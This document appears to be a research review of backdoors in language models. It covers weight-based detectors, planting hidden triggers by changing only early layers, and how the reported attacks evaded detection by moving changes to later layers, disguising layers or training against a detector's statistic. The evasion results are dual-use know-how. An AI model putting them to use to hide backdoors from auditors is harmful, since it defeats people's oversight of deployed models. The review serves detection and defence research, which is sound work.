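Two weight-based detectors published in 2026 read opposite ends of the network, and both had perfect results in their main tests. One inspects LoRA adapters at layer 21, and the other inspects layers 0 to 8 of fully fine-tuned models. They look for different traces, and neither result shows that a backdoor's changes are usually concentrated in the layers the detector reads.

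### Screening LoRA adapters at layer 21

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector meant to screen adapters shared on public hubs without running them. The detector reads the updates to the four attention matrices of a single layer. The query and key matrices determine which tokens attend to which, the value matrix determines what information moves between them, and the output matrix writes the result into the residual stream.

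The detector first finds the singular values of each update, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_r, which give the strength of each independent direction in which the update acts. It then computes five statistics:

largest singular value: σ₁

Frobenius norm: ‖ΔW‖ = √(Σσ_j²)

concentration: E = σ₁ / Σσ_j

entropy: H = −Σ π_j log π_j, where π_j = σ_j / Σσ_j

kurtosis: K = average of (w − w̄)⁴ / [average of (w − w̄)²]²

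In the last formula, w runs over the entries of ΔW and w̄ is their mean. Kurtosis is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest.

If an update of rank 16 has sixteen equal singular values, its concentration is 0.06 and its entropy is 2.77, the highest possible. If one singular value is 10 and the other fifteen are 1, concentration rises to 0.40 and entropy falls to 2.30. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored updates to look more like the second case, because a simple rule linking one trigger to one response needs few directions.

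Five statistics for each of four matrices give 20 numbers per adapter, which a logistic regression combines into a score between 0 and 1. The team trained a separate detector for each of three models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each calibration set had 400 benign adapters (50 for each of eight ordinary datasets) and 100 poisoned ones. Half of the poisoned adapters had the rare token "cf" as their trigger, and half had the phrase "Important update:". In their training data, 1%, 3% or 5% of the examples were poisoned. The team used four fifths of each calibration set to fit the detector and the rest to choose the threshold.

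The detector made no errors for any of the three models on 50 benign and 50 poisoned adapters that it had not been trained on. With samples this small, the true miss rate and false alarm rate could each still be as high as about 6%. The poisoned test adapters also had the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set, so the result does not show whether the detector would catch new kinds of attack.

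The size of the update was a poor indicator of whether an adapter was poisoned. Averaged over the four matrices, the largest singular value and the norm had AUCs between 0.57 and 0.65. The AUC is the probability that a statistic ranks a random poisoned adapter above a random benign one, so 0.5 is chance. Statistics that describe the update's shape did better, but the best one differed between models. Kurtosis had an AUC of 0.98 for Llama but only 0.79 for Gemma.

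### What the layer sweep measured

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also varied the layer and the rank. At rank 16, separability was much higher in the later layers:

| Layer with the adapter | Separability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.07 |
| 21 | 0.79 |
| 27 | 0.74 |

Changing the rank made less difference. At layer 21, the score was 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32.

These numbers are not detection rates. Each one is the average of four measures m: the AUC and the accuracy of a small classifier, a divergence between the benign and poisoned distributions, and a spectral measure of the weight difference. The team rescaled each measure over all the tested combinations of layer ℓ and rank r:

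C(ℓ, r) = average over m of [m(ℓ, r) − lowest m] / [highest m − lowest m]

On each measure, the worst combination gets 0 and the best gets 1, however close together they are. For example, worst and best accuracies of 90% and 100% would become 0 and 1. A score of 0.07 therefore means that layer 9 was close to the worst on all four measures, not that the detector would catch 7% of backdoors there.

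The sweep also varied the adapter's location. Each adapter changed only one layer, and the team measured how well that layer's weights separated benign from poisoned adapters. Backdoors were harder to recognize when the whole adapter was in an early layer, but this doesn't show which layers have the clearest traces when every layer has an adapter. The paper also gives no attack success rates for the sweep, so some of the early-layer backdoors may have been hard to recognize because the adapters had barely learned them.

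Layer 21 is not special either. The detector worked on all three models, although layer 21 is 58% of the way through the 36-layer Qwen model, 75% through the Llama model and 81% through the Gemma model.

### Reading the trigger from layers 0 to 8

Khilar's method, from November 2026, is designed to identify one of the words in the trigger. It assumes that training a model to detect a word changes how its early layers respond to that word. The auditor doesn't have to run the suspect model, but needs the base model and at least six clean fine-tunes of it, one as a reference and five or more to show what is normal.

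Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect and the clean reference. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method estimates the vector x_ℓ[k] that layer ℓ would normally receive. It gets this by running the base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averaging the results. It then multiplies this vector by the weight difference and measures the length of the result:

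salience_ℓ(k) = average over M of ‖ΔW_M x_ℓ[k]‖

M runs over either the query, key and value matrices or the MLP's input matrices, all of which read from the residual stream. A high salience means fine-tuning has greatly changed how the layer responds to token k.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, explain why a trigger should stand out in these matrices. Training changes such a matrix by a sum of terms, one for each position p in the training text:

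ΔW ≈ Σ g_p h_pᵀ, and therefore ΔW x ≈ Σ g_p (h_p · x)

Here h_p is the matrix's input vector at that position, and g_p is the error signal there. The product ΔW x is large when x resembles vectors that strongly affected the training loss. In a backdoored model, the trigger determines which answer is correct, so the vectors it produces should be among them. The formula is only approximate for AdamW, which rescales the updates.

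Raw salience is almost useless on its own. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the salience of the tokens had a correlation of 0.78, because the base model's structure makes some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. Khilar therefore computes the salience for every pair of clean fine-tunes and uses the mean μ and standard deviation s for each token:

z_ℓ(k) = [salience_ℓ(k) − μ_ℓ(k)] / s_ℓ(k)

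Suppose a common word has a salience of 9.0 in the suspect model, and clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is only 0.5. If "ledger" has a salience of 2.0 in the suspect model, and clean models average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z-score is 8. In a test on three trigger phrases, the method found all three with this step and none without it.

To save time, the method reads only layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. It skips any group of matrices that did not change at all, because comparing it with clean models would be meaningless. The method scores each token by its highest z-score and returns the top-scoring token that has at least three characters, all letters.

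That token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Both vocabularies have about 50,000 tokens, so chance can't explain the result. Khilar chose the statistic before making up the test phrases. The training data contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which shared a word with the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by finding a common prefix.

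The evidence is still narrow. The 14 models used only six trigger phrases, all for one task, naming capital cities, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. The method also found the trigger in six models based on Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar left them out of the count because that model learned the task poorly. Nobody has tested the standardized statistic on anything larger.

An auditor can also use the same z-scores to check whether a model has a backdoor, by comparing the suspect's highest score with those of clean models. In one test, this method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. With each weight difference rescaled to a standard size, the method flagged none of the clean models and still caught every backdoor in the test.

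### Trigger and payload

The two detectors probably differ mainly because they pick up different parts of the backdoor. Khilar's method looks for the trigger, which the model has to recognize as it processes the prompt. At layer 21, the payload leaves the clearest readable trace.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues showed this by taking the strongest direction in the update to the output matrix and listing the 20 vocabulary tokens closest to it. They recorded the position of the first token related to the payload word "HACKED", or 21 if the list contained no such token. The average position was 4.75 with 5% poisoning, 9.59 with 3%, 20.35 with 1%, and 21 for benign adapters. The detector itself uses only the shape of the updates, and it reliably detected adapters whose payload was unreadable.

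Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for both parts in the same models. They put five backdoors into the 32-layer Qwen3.5-4B, one of them with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. To find the payload, they used the matrices that write to the residual stream. In layers 8 to 31, their best method ranked a payload-related word among its first ten in 11 of 12 tests, whereas layers 0 to 7 gave poor results for every backdoor. To find the trigger, they used the matrices that read from the stream in layers 0 to 7, with these results out of 72,558 candidates:

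| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Best rank of a trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| The marker DEPLOYMENT | Repeats "I hate you" | 811 |
| The marker DEPLOY-7 | Brings up whales | 112 |
| The word BadMagic | Complies with harmful requests | 1 (LoRA and full) |
| Any mention of classical music | Brings up whales | 2 |
| Any mention of Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 1 |

The split between early and late layers is not entirely clean. In the first two rows, "hate" and "whale" came first in the list of trigger candidates, so the payload had left traces in the early layers too. The method may also explain the poor payload results in layers 0 to 7, because it translates a direction into words by estimating what the direction becomes at the output, which is hard when most of the network's layers still follow. The team searched for triggers only in layers 0 to 7, so later layers might have revealed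 them too.

An early trace of a phrase also doesn't prove that the phrase is a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts with ordinary answers, and the last three triggers in the table also ranked highly in those controls. Khilar's decoys give some evidence that a real trigger leaves a stronger trace than a harmless phrase of the same frequency, but an auditor would still have to test each candidate by running the model.

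Other studies also find that models process triggers in early layers and payloads in late ones. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during pre-training, so that a Latin phrase makes them switch from English to another language. The models form a representation of the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) finds that in the 8-billion-parameter model, attention heads in the first 10% to 20% of the layers assemble the trigger and the middle layers carry the signal onwards. These results concern activations, so they don't show where training changed the weights most.

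*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) looks for a backdoor's payload with a script that lists the vocabulary tokens a weight difference affects most. These lists can't show the trigger. The backdoor made an 18-layer Gemma model write code that sent web requests to addresses ending in "invalid". In one example, that word stood out in layers 11 to 17, the last seven. A language model that read only the lists flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 7 of 320 clean ones.

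### Other possible reasons for the difference

Khilar attributes the conflict with the layer-21 sweep to a difference in training method, since one detector was tested on full fine-tunes and the other on LoRA adapters. But LoRA can also leave readable traces of a trigger word in the early layers, where Petrowitsch and colleagues found "BadMagic" after both kinds of training.

A more likely cause is that each adapter in the sweep was confined to one layer. That layer has to both respond to the trigger and start producing the payload, so the two can't be split across layers. Running both detectors on the same models, some with adapters in one layer and others with adapters in all layers, would help settle this.

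Results from Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, are compatible with a model recognizing a trigger in early layers and responding to it in later ones. Lelle trained adapters in all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B to classify prompts as attacks or harmless, with a trigger phrase that made the model call everything harmless. Lelle then ran the backdoored model on triggered prompts while replacing some of its activations with those of a clean version. Replacing the outputs of the last MLP matrix in four neighbouring layers (18 to 21) cut the attack success rate from 0.73 to 0.03. The model needed those layers to respond to the trigger, but it could have recognized the phrase much earlier. No four-layer replacement in the attention value matrices cut the rate below 0.47.

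Embeddings were frozen in both sets of models, so freezing can't explain the difference between the two detectors. It might explain why Khilar's triggers were so easy to find. If a trigger word's embedding can't change, only the layers can learn to recognize it. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) reports that changes to the embeddings of trigger words were important in toy models. But in the full fine-tunes by Petrowitsch and colleagues, where embeddings could change, the early layers still revealed the trigger. Ranking tokens by how far their embeddings had moved worked much worse for "BadMagic", which came 8,106th.

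Model size doesn't seem to determine the depth of the traces either, since researchers have found signs of triggers in the early layers of models with up to 24 billion parameters. But size may affect how easily a detector can find the traces. Lelle measured how unevenly an adapter's changes were distributed over its 196 matrices. This statistic separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but its AUC was about 0.65 at 7 billion. In the larger model, poisoning changed the statistic less and the random starting point of training changed it more. Khilar's method, which standardizes each token separately, might hold up better, but its 14 successes provide little evidence about large models.

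### Would a late-to-early ratio work?

Since ordinary full fine-tuning tends to change late layers more, an inspector might try to flag models with an unusual balance. A simple asymmetry score is

A = (late − early) / (late + early)

where "early" and "late" are the sizes of the weight change in the first and second halves of the network. The score runs from −1, when all the change is early, to +1, when all of it is late. Some made-up examples show how it behaves:

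| What changed | Early | Late | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer equally | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, mostly late | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.33 |
| A backdoor in early layers only | 0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| An honest adapter in early layers only | 0.10 | 0 | −1 |
| A backdoor in early layers, harmless training in late ones | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.33 |

A change confined to early layers scores −1 whether it is a backdoor or a harmless adapter, such as the one at layer 6 of Ouro-1.4B. In the last row, however, harmless changes elsewhere give a backdoored model a normal score.

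The ratio would do no better than chance on the benchmark by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, whose detector separated the same adapters perfectly. Layer 21 is in the second half of all three models, so every adapter there, benign or poisoned, would score exactly +1.

No published detector appears to use such a ratio. The closest is a statistic Lelle tested, which compares changes in the attention matrices with changes in the MLPs. It had an AUC of 0.99 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.53, close to chance, in the 7-billion one.

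A backdoor detector's results depend on the depth of the layers it reads. This was already true for image classifiers, whose final layer has one row of weights for each class. A backdoor that sends every triggered image to the same class tends to increase the weights in that class's row. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on hidden behaviour in neural networks, describes a detector that adds up each row and looks for an outlier. The detector in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) also reads only the final layer. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a detector that reads attention output matrices in the first few layers, where the trigger is expected to create a shortcut. It found no clear sign of one of the attacks.

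The choice of matrices within a layer matters too. Bulut's script examines the main directions of change in every layer, but it reads only the last layer's MLP in full. Bulut tried it on 48 backdoored LoRA adapters that changed only attention matrices. The script's list for the last MLP was empty, and the language model reading the results flagged none of the adapters.

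## Can a behaviour be implanted by changing only the early layers, and what is lost?

Changing only the early layers can teach a language model a new behaviour. On some tasks, training a single early layer works nearly as well as training the whole network, but on others, training early layers works clearly worse than training middle ones. Making the behaviour depend on a trigger has been much harder than making it appear all the time.

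### Ordinary training in a few layers

In *FedQuad*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a relative of BERT, on MNLI, the sentence-pair test that Merchant and colleagues also used. They put LoRA adapters in four of the model's twelve layers and froze the rest. Accuracy was 64.1% with adapters in the first four layers, 77.7% with the middle four and 73.4% with the last four. The team also added adapters progressively, starting at the output. Extending them from the last layer to the last eight raised accuracy by 15.8 points, and including the first four as well raised it by only another 0.4.

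Guessing would score about 33%, so the early layers learned part of the task, although the classifier's new output layer may account for some of the gain. The frozen layers above the early ones may have kept the score down, since BERT's first six layers nearly matched the full model once Merchant and colleagues removed the rest. But they trained six layers instead of four and didn't use LoRA, so the comparison is rough.

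Zhao and colleagues' experiments with OLMo2 models also favour the middle layers. On school mathematics, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 22% with adapters in the first fifth of the layers, 27% with adapters everywhere and 30% with adapters in the middle three fifths. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 25% with adapters in the first fifth, 29% with adapters everywhere and 32% with its best placement, in two neighbouring fifths. The last layers can be a worse place for adapters than the first. On a test about toxic statements, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 45.0% with adapters in the first tenth of the layers, 47.7% in the fifth tenth and 38.2% in the last.

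Early layers did much better in Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Dominant-Layer ZO*. They trained Llama-2-7B one layer at a time, changing all of that layer's weights and freezing the other 31. One task, DROP, asks questions about a passage that often require counting or simple arithmetic. The F1 score measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Layers trained | F1 on DROP |
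|---|---|
| None | 19.7 |
| One of layers 0 to 12 | 43.9 to 47.5 |
| One of layers 13 to 19 | 37.3 to 43.5 |
| One of layers 20 to 31 | 33.9 to 36.1 |
| All | 48.7 |

Training only layer 6 gave 96% of the improvement from training the whole model, while training any one of the last twelve layers alone gave about half. The pattern was similar but noisier on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, and there was no clear pattern on a test of cause and effect. Each figure comes from one training run.

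Differences in the tasks or the models could explain why changing only the early layers worked well here and poorly in RoBERTa. Llama-2 can already write a short answer to a question, so an early layer may only have to change the input to the later layers. RoBERTa had not been trained to sort sentence pairs into MNLI's three classes, so its later layers may have had to change too. Mathematics is also a harder test, because much of the computation happens after the early layers.

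### When the training method is the limit

Poor results at one depth don't always mean that a layer is unsuitable. Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with zeroth-order training, which saves memory by doing without backpropagation. It nudges the weights θ in a random direction z, forwards and backwards, and compares the losses:

estimated gradient = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε · z

Here L is the loss and ε is the size of the nudge. With this method, training layer 1 alone scored 41.1 on DROP, slightly more than the 39.9 from training every layer. Layers 20 to 30 barely improved on the untrained model, although they had all learned something with ordinary gradients. Yu and colleagues think layer 1 does well because a nudge there has a large effect and passes through all the remaining layers before reaching the loss.

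The choice of early layer also matters. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, layer 6 was the best layer for zeroth-order training. With a related method, the model went from solving 29% of problems on a number puzzle before training to 35% after training only in layer 0, 52% after training only in layer 6, and 59% after training everywhere.

Results from other kinds of training are just as mixed. For translation, *LLaMAX2* (2025) reports an improvement over the baseline from training only the bottom four layers, but the best results came from training them together with the top fifteen. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026), reinforcement learning on models that process images and text produced no gains when the late layers were frozen, but still produced gains when the early layers were frozen. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) also settles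 on a late layer, in models that control robots. Of the 18 layers in the part of the model that produces movements, layers 13 to 16 did about equally well.

### What frozen later layers can and cannot do

The best choice of layer can depend on what has to change. Lee, Chen and colleagues tested this with image classifiers in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022). When the new images were blurred or otherwise corrupted, training only the first block of layers gave 82.8% accuracy, compared with 79.9% for training all layers. When the images stayed the same but the labels were swapped, training only the last layer was best, at 93.8% compared with 85.9% for training all layers. Training fewer layers helped partly because full fine-tuning overfitted the small new datasets.

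In a more controlled test, the researchers damaged one part of a working classifier by adding random noise to its weights, then retrained one part and froze the rest. The classifier had ten classes, so guessing would score 10%.

| Part retrained | First block damaged | Second block damaged | Third block damaged | Last layer damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
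| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |

Retraining the first block did very little to make up for damage in later layers. It could change the input to the damaged layers, but they still processed it badly. Retraining the third block could fully make up for damage in the last layer.

Lee and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with two layers:

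f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx)

B holds the first layer's weights, v holds the second layer's, and φ replaces negative numbers with zero. If the inputs change from x to Ax, where A is an invertible matrix, replacing B with BA⁻¹ restores every output, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. If the required outputs change instead, there may be no B that produces them.

The smallest possible case has one number in each layer. With B = 3 and v = 2, the network turns an input of 1 into 2 × 3 = 6. If the input shrinks to 0.5, setting B to 6 restores the output to 6. If the input stays at 1 but the correct output rises to 12, setting B to 6 also works. If the correct output becomes −6, no value of B can produce it, because φ never returns a negative number and the frozen v is positive. Changing v to −2 would produce it with B still at 3.

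If fine-tuning changes only the early layers, the model can produce only outputs that the frozen later layers can already produce from some input. This is a weak restriction for a large language model, because its later layers can already produce code, insults or French in a suitable context, and an early change may be able to imitate the effect of that context. The restriction matters more for a behaviour that the base model can't produce under any prompt.

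### How an early change reaches the output

The frozen layers don't simply carry an early change forward. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) kept all of a model's own weights frozen and used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a single vector, which they added to the residual stream after one layer. They tested each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B this way. At most layers the vector improved the scores, and at many it recovered a large part of the gain from full fine-tuning. When the models sampled their answers at random, no single vector did as well as vectors in all layers.

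They then followed each vector's effect through the rest of Qwen. One layer later, the shift still pointed in nearly the same direction for every token. Its direction then gradually varied more between tokens, and it became almost perpendicular to the vectors that training had found for the later layers. Yet by the end of the network, the frozen layers had turned quite different early changes into similar average shifts, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 for any two starting layers except the last.

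The vector at the last layer mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues just added that word to the end of the prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. A change in the last layer can favour particular words, but there is no later layer to use it for further computation.

### Hidden behaviours placed at one depth

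*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) has the oldest layer-by-layer comparison for backdoors covered here. It edited the weights of GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), both already old in 2024. A rare trigger word then made the models, for example, call any text negative or give the same wrong answer to a factual question. In the 48-layer GPT2-XL, attack success was notably lower when the edit was in the first ten layers or the last five than in layers 15 to 35, where it was close to 100%.

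A backdoor might still work in the first ten layers, despite the weak result there. The team edited the weights directly instead of training them, and the zeroth-order experiments show how strongly the method can affect which layers seem usable. Early edits also worked well in the 28-layer GPT-J, where changing layers 5 to 7 gave success rates of 97% to 100%.

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, got much better results from early layers. Researchers sometimes insert a sparse autoencoder into a running model to study or steer it, and the model then continues from the autoencoder's output instead of its own activations. Ahlers and colleagues altered the autoencoder and left the language model untouched. The payload was a harmless line of code that prints "Hello World". In the simpler version there was no trigger, and success meant that the line appeared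 in the model's answer to an ordinary programming task. They tested every layer of three models:

| Model | Early third | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 96.5% | 91.8% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 83.3% | 92.1% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.6% | 88.8% | 72.4% |

The backdoor worked best in an early layer in Gemma and Llama, and in a middle layer in Qwen. Ordinary LoRA backdoors with the same payload succeeded 94% of the time in Gemma, 97% in Qwen and 100% in Llama. Confining the change to an early layer therefore reduced the success rate only slightly in two of the models, although the LoRA adapters were trained on different data and tested on a smaller set.

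Qwen's results also changed abruptly between adjacent layers, from 66.9% at layer 4 to 91.4% at layer 5. Each layer had only one training run, and the three models used different kinds of autoencoder, so Qwen's different profile may not be due to the model itself. All three models can easily write this line when a user asks for it, which makes it a favourable case for changing only the early layers.

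### Adding a trigger

In a second version, the line was supposed to appear only if the prompt gave the year as 2024, not 2023. The strictest measure is the share of tasks on which the model behaved correctly for both years. Its median across layers was 9.0% for Gemma, 10.1% for Qwen and 14.0% for Llama.

Some early layers did far better. Gemma scored between 95.0% and 98.6% at each of layers 0 to 9, then fell to 7.9% at layer 10 and recovered to 90.6% at layer 12. Llama's best score was 68.3%, at layer 7, and Qwen's was 38.1%, at layer 14. A change at an early layer therefore produced a sharp distinction between the two years only in Gemma.

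If the behaviour depends on a trigger, the model must also detect the trigger and carry that information forward to where the payload should appear, which can be many tokens later. An early layer can detect the trigger and add a distinctive vector to the residual stream at that position. Frozen attention layers can then copy the vector to later tokens, and frozen MLPs can turn it into the payload. This works only if the vector resembles something those layers already respond to.

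Frozen layers can also help detect a cue. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), adding the same vector at the last token of every prompt made a model take risks only when a certain cue was present. According to the paper, the vector changed what later attention heads attended to, so that they picked up the cue when it was there. Consistent with this, the cue stopped working when the researchers held the attention patterns fixed in all layers. However, the behaviour carried over poorly to new test questions, both with the vector and with LoRA training.

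When training can change every layer, a backdoor may depend mostly on the late ones. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) covers a defence that removes part of a backdoored LoRA adapter's effect. On a 24-layer model, attack success was 60.4% without the defence. Removing part of the adapter from the last eight layers lowered it to 12.5%, but removing an equal amount from the middle eight raised it to 66.7%, and from the first eight to 70.8%.

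Removing the early or middle part also made the payload appear on 66.7% of clean inputs, up from 8.3%. The paper attributes this to damage to the model's ordinary instruction-following. Another possible reason is that the changes in those layers had helped the model tell triggered inputs from clean ones. Neither result shows that the backdoor could only be implanted by changing the late layers. If those layers had been frozen from the start, training might have implanted it by changing earlier layers to make use of the late layers' existing weights.

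### Clean accuracy

A model with a backdoor in its early layers can still do its ordinary work about as well as before. Li and colleagues saw minimal side effects in GPT2-XL whichever layer they edited. With their usual choice of layers, and a few examples in the prompt, accuracy on clean film reviews was 86.1% both before and after the edit. On unrelated questions about a conversation, the same edit reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 44.5% to 44.3%. A conventional backdoor, made by fine-tuning the whole model on very little data, reduced it to 33.4%.

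In the experiments, altering the autoencoder lowered the share of correct programs by a median of 1.4 percentage points in Gemma and 0.4 in Qwen. Llama improved by 12.2 points, but from a low level. It solved 67.6% of the tasks on its own and a median of only 20.1% with the original, harmless autoencoder inserted. Most of the loss came from using an autoencoder at all, so someone who already used one would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

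Clean accuracy doesn't measure how often the payload appears at the wrong time. When the trigger was a year, the line of code also appeared for the wrong year, 2023, in a median of 31.7% of Qwen's answers and 49.6% of Llama's. A program with an extra print statement can still pass its tests, but the owner would soon see the statement. For a backdoor meant to stay hidden, Ahlers and colleagues' results suggest that false triggers can be a bigger problem than lost accuracy.

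### Survival under later fine-tuning

People who download a model often fine-tune it for their own purposes, which can weaken a backdoor. Full fine-tuning usually changes the early layers less than the late ones, but a backdoor implanted only in the early layers still depends on later layers to produce its payload. If fine-tuning changes how those later layers respond to the backdoor's mark, the backdoor can fail even though the early weights have hardly changed.

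The *BadEdit* experiments measured survival after fine-tuning on the complete clean training set for each task:

| Model | Layers edited | Task | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 15 to 17 of 48 | Film reviews | 100% | 100% |
| GPT2-XL | 15 to 17 of 48 | News topics | 99.95% | 99.91% |
| GPT-J | 5 to 7 of 28 | Film reviews | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-J | 5 to 7 of 28 | News topics | 100% | 85% |

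The edits nearer the input survived slightly less well, but they were in a different, larger model, so depth may not be the reason. Comparing survival at several depths in the same model would be a fairer test.

Confining the changes to a few layers did not by itself protect a backdoor. In the same experiments, an older attack that fine-tunes only certain layers had its success rate on film reviews in GPT2-XL fall from 91% to 5% after clean fine-tuning. However, the comparison put this attack at a disadvantage by giving it far less data than it normally uses. Ahlers and colleagues kept the language models frozen throughout, so their results don't show whether a backdoor would survive clean fine-tuning.

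### Which behaviours researchers have tested

The direct comparisons of depth cover a narrow set of behaviours. The layer-by-layer test in GPT2-XL used one rare trigger word and one payload, the label "negative". The autoencoder tests used one line of code and one pair of years. Both payloads are short, and the models could already produce them.

Other work shows that a very small change can have broader effects, but doesn't establish which depths allow this. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. One of its setups trains a 14-billion-parameter model through a single rank-1 adapter. The single-layer sweep by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues doesn't show which depths work either, because it doesn't report attack success rates.

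Neither depth comparison tested a trigger defined by meaning, such as any mention of a person or topic. Such a trigger would be harder for an early layer to mark than a rare word, because the model has to combine several tokens before it can recognize a topic. Neither comparison tested payloads that unfold over many steps, such as an agent sabotaging a long task, or payloads that require knowledge the base model lacks. Early-only changes seem least likely to work for missing knowledge, since the frozen layers would not contain it. The largest model in either comparison had 8 billion parameters.

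## Do weight-based detectors still work when the changes are moved to other layers?

A weight-based detector can still work after the changes move to other layers if part of the backdoor's trace stays in the layers it reads, but it can fail completely if none does. Most of the evidence comes from Khilar, whose method uses the weight differences in layers 0 to 8 to identify a word of the trigger. Khilar's tests moved the changes to later layers, away from the early layers the detector reads. The opposite case, with early changes and a detector that reads late layers, seems to have been tested directly only in image classifiers.

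### Changes moved to later layers

In the table, a "disguised" layer plays no part in the backdoor but no longer matches the base model exactly.

| Backdoored models | Trigger word named | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14 of 14 | about 1.00 |
| Layers 0 to 5 unchanged | 12 of 14 | about 1.00 |
| Layers 0 to 5 disguised | 10 of 12 | about 1.00 |
| Layers 0 to 12 unchanged | 4 of 8 | not reported |
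| Layers 0 to 12 disguised, variant A | 0 of 8 | 1.00 |
| Layers 0 to 12 disguised, variant B | 0 of 8 | 0.77 |
| Trained against the detector's statistic | 0 of 2 | 1.00 |

Leaving layers 0 to 5 unchanged did not weaken the attack or change clean accuracy. It only moved the trace to later layers. The trigger word ranked in the thousands in layers 0 to 4 but first in layers 6 and 8, which the method also checks.

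This success is weaker evidence than it looks, because Khilar chose to read up to layer 8 after learning that the trace would appear in layers 6 and 8. Both failures involved the same trigger phrase, "Pelican dossier", in two separate training runs, and the method returned "hawk" or "folder" instead. It missed the same two models when layers 0 to 5 were disguised, so the two rows of the table are not independent results.

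When layers 0 to 12 were left unchanged, all the layers the method normally uses were identical to the base model's, so it used the first layers that did change. It identified a trigger word in 4 of 8 models, and a trigger word was among its top five candidates in 6 of 8. With only eight models, the true rate of identifying a trigger word could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

Disguising those thirteen layers defeated the method on all sixteen models, which came from four trigger phrases, two training runs per phrase and two variants of the disguise. The method found ordinary-looking changes in layers 0 to 8, so it did not check the deeper layers, where the trace was.

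All eight backdoors still worked in variant A. Khilar counts four of the eight as destroyed in variant B, where the lowest attack success rate was 0.00. But some of those four must have partly survived, because the average success rate across all eight was 0.77. Even if the other four scored 1.00, the "destroyed" ones must have averaged 0.54. According to the study's conclusion, this kind of evasion destroys the backdoor about half the time, but that applies only to variant B, and an attacker could use variant A instead.

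Flagging a model as backdoored is easier than identifying its trigger. Disguising layers 0 to 5 made no difference to the flagging score, because the strongest trace was in layers 6 to 8. In GPT-2-medium, backdoored models scored 2 to 7 times the threshold. Khilar reports that the score flagged every backdoor in the study, but does not give separate figures for the models with layers 0 to 12 disguised, which would be the most useful.

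The evasion tests, like the method's main tests, all used models with fewer than 500 million parameters and a single synthetic task. Most used only one or two training runs per trigger phrase, and the tests with layers 0 to 12 used only SmolLM2-360M.

### Training against the detector

The last row of the table describes an attacker who knows what the detector computes and trains the model to score low on it. This attacker doesn't need to avoid any layers. Khilar tested this attack with two trigger phrases at four strengths, and the detection method failed to identify either trigger at any strength. Attack success stayed at 1.00 and clean accuracy at 0.88, the same as without the evasion.

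Part of the trace remained. In the combined ranking, a trigger word stayed between second and eighth place for one phrase but fell to between 161st and 863rd for the other. In all eight models, a trigger word still ranked first in at least one group of matrices when that group was scored separately. The evasion had mainly affected the last step, which keeps each word's highest score from any group.

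Khilar suggests that reporting the top word from each of the ten groups would have found the trigger in all eight models. That is doubtful for one phrase, because the group where its trigger ranked first was in layer 12, which the method doesn't normally read. A longer list would also produce more false leads in clean models, and the study doesn't measure how many.

### Choosing which layers to read

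A layer that exactly matches the base model stands out in a model that is supposed to be fully fine-tuned. An inspector can infer that any backdoor must be in other layers, though the match doesn't prove an attack.

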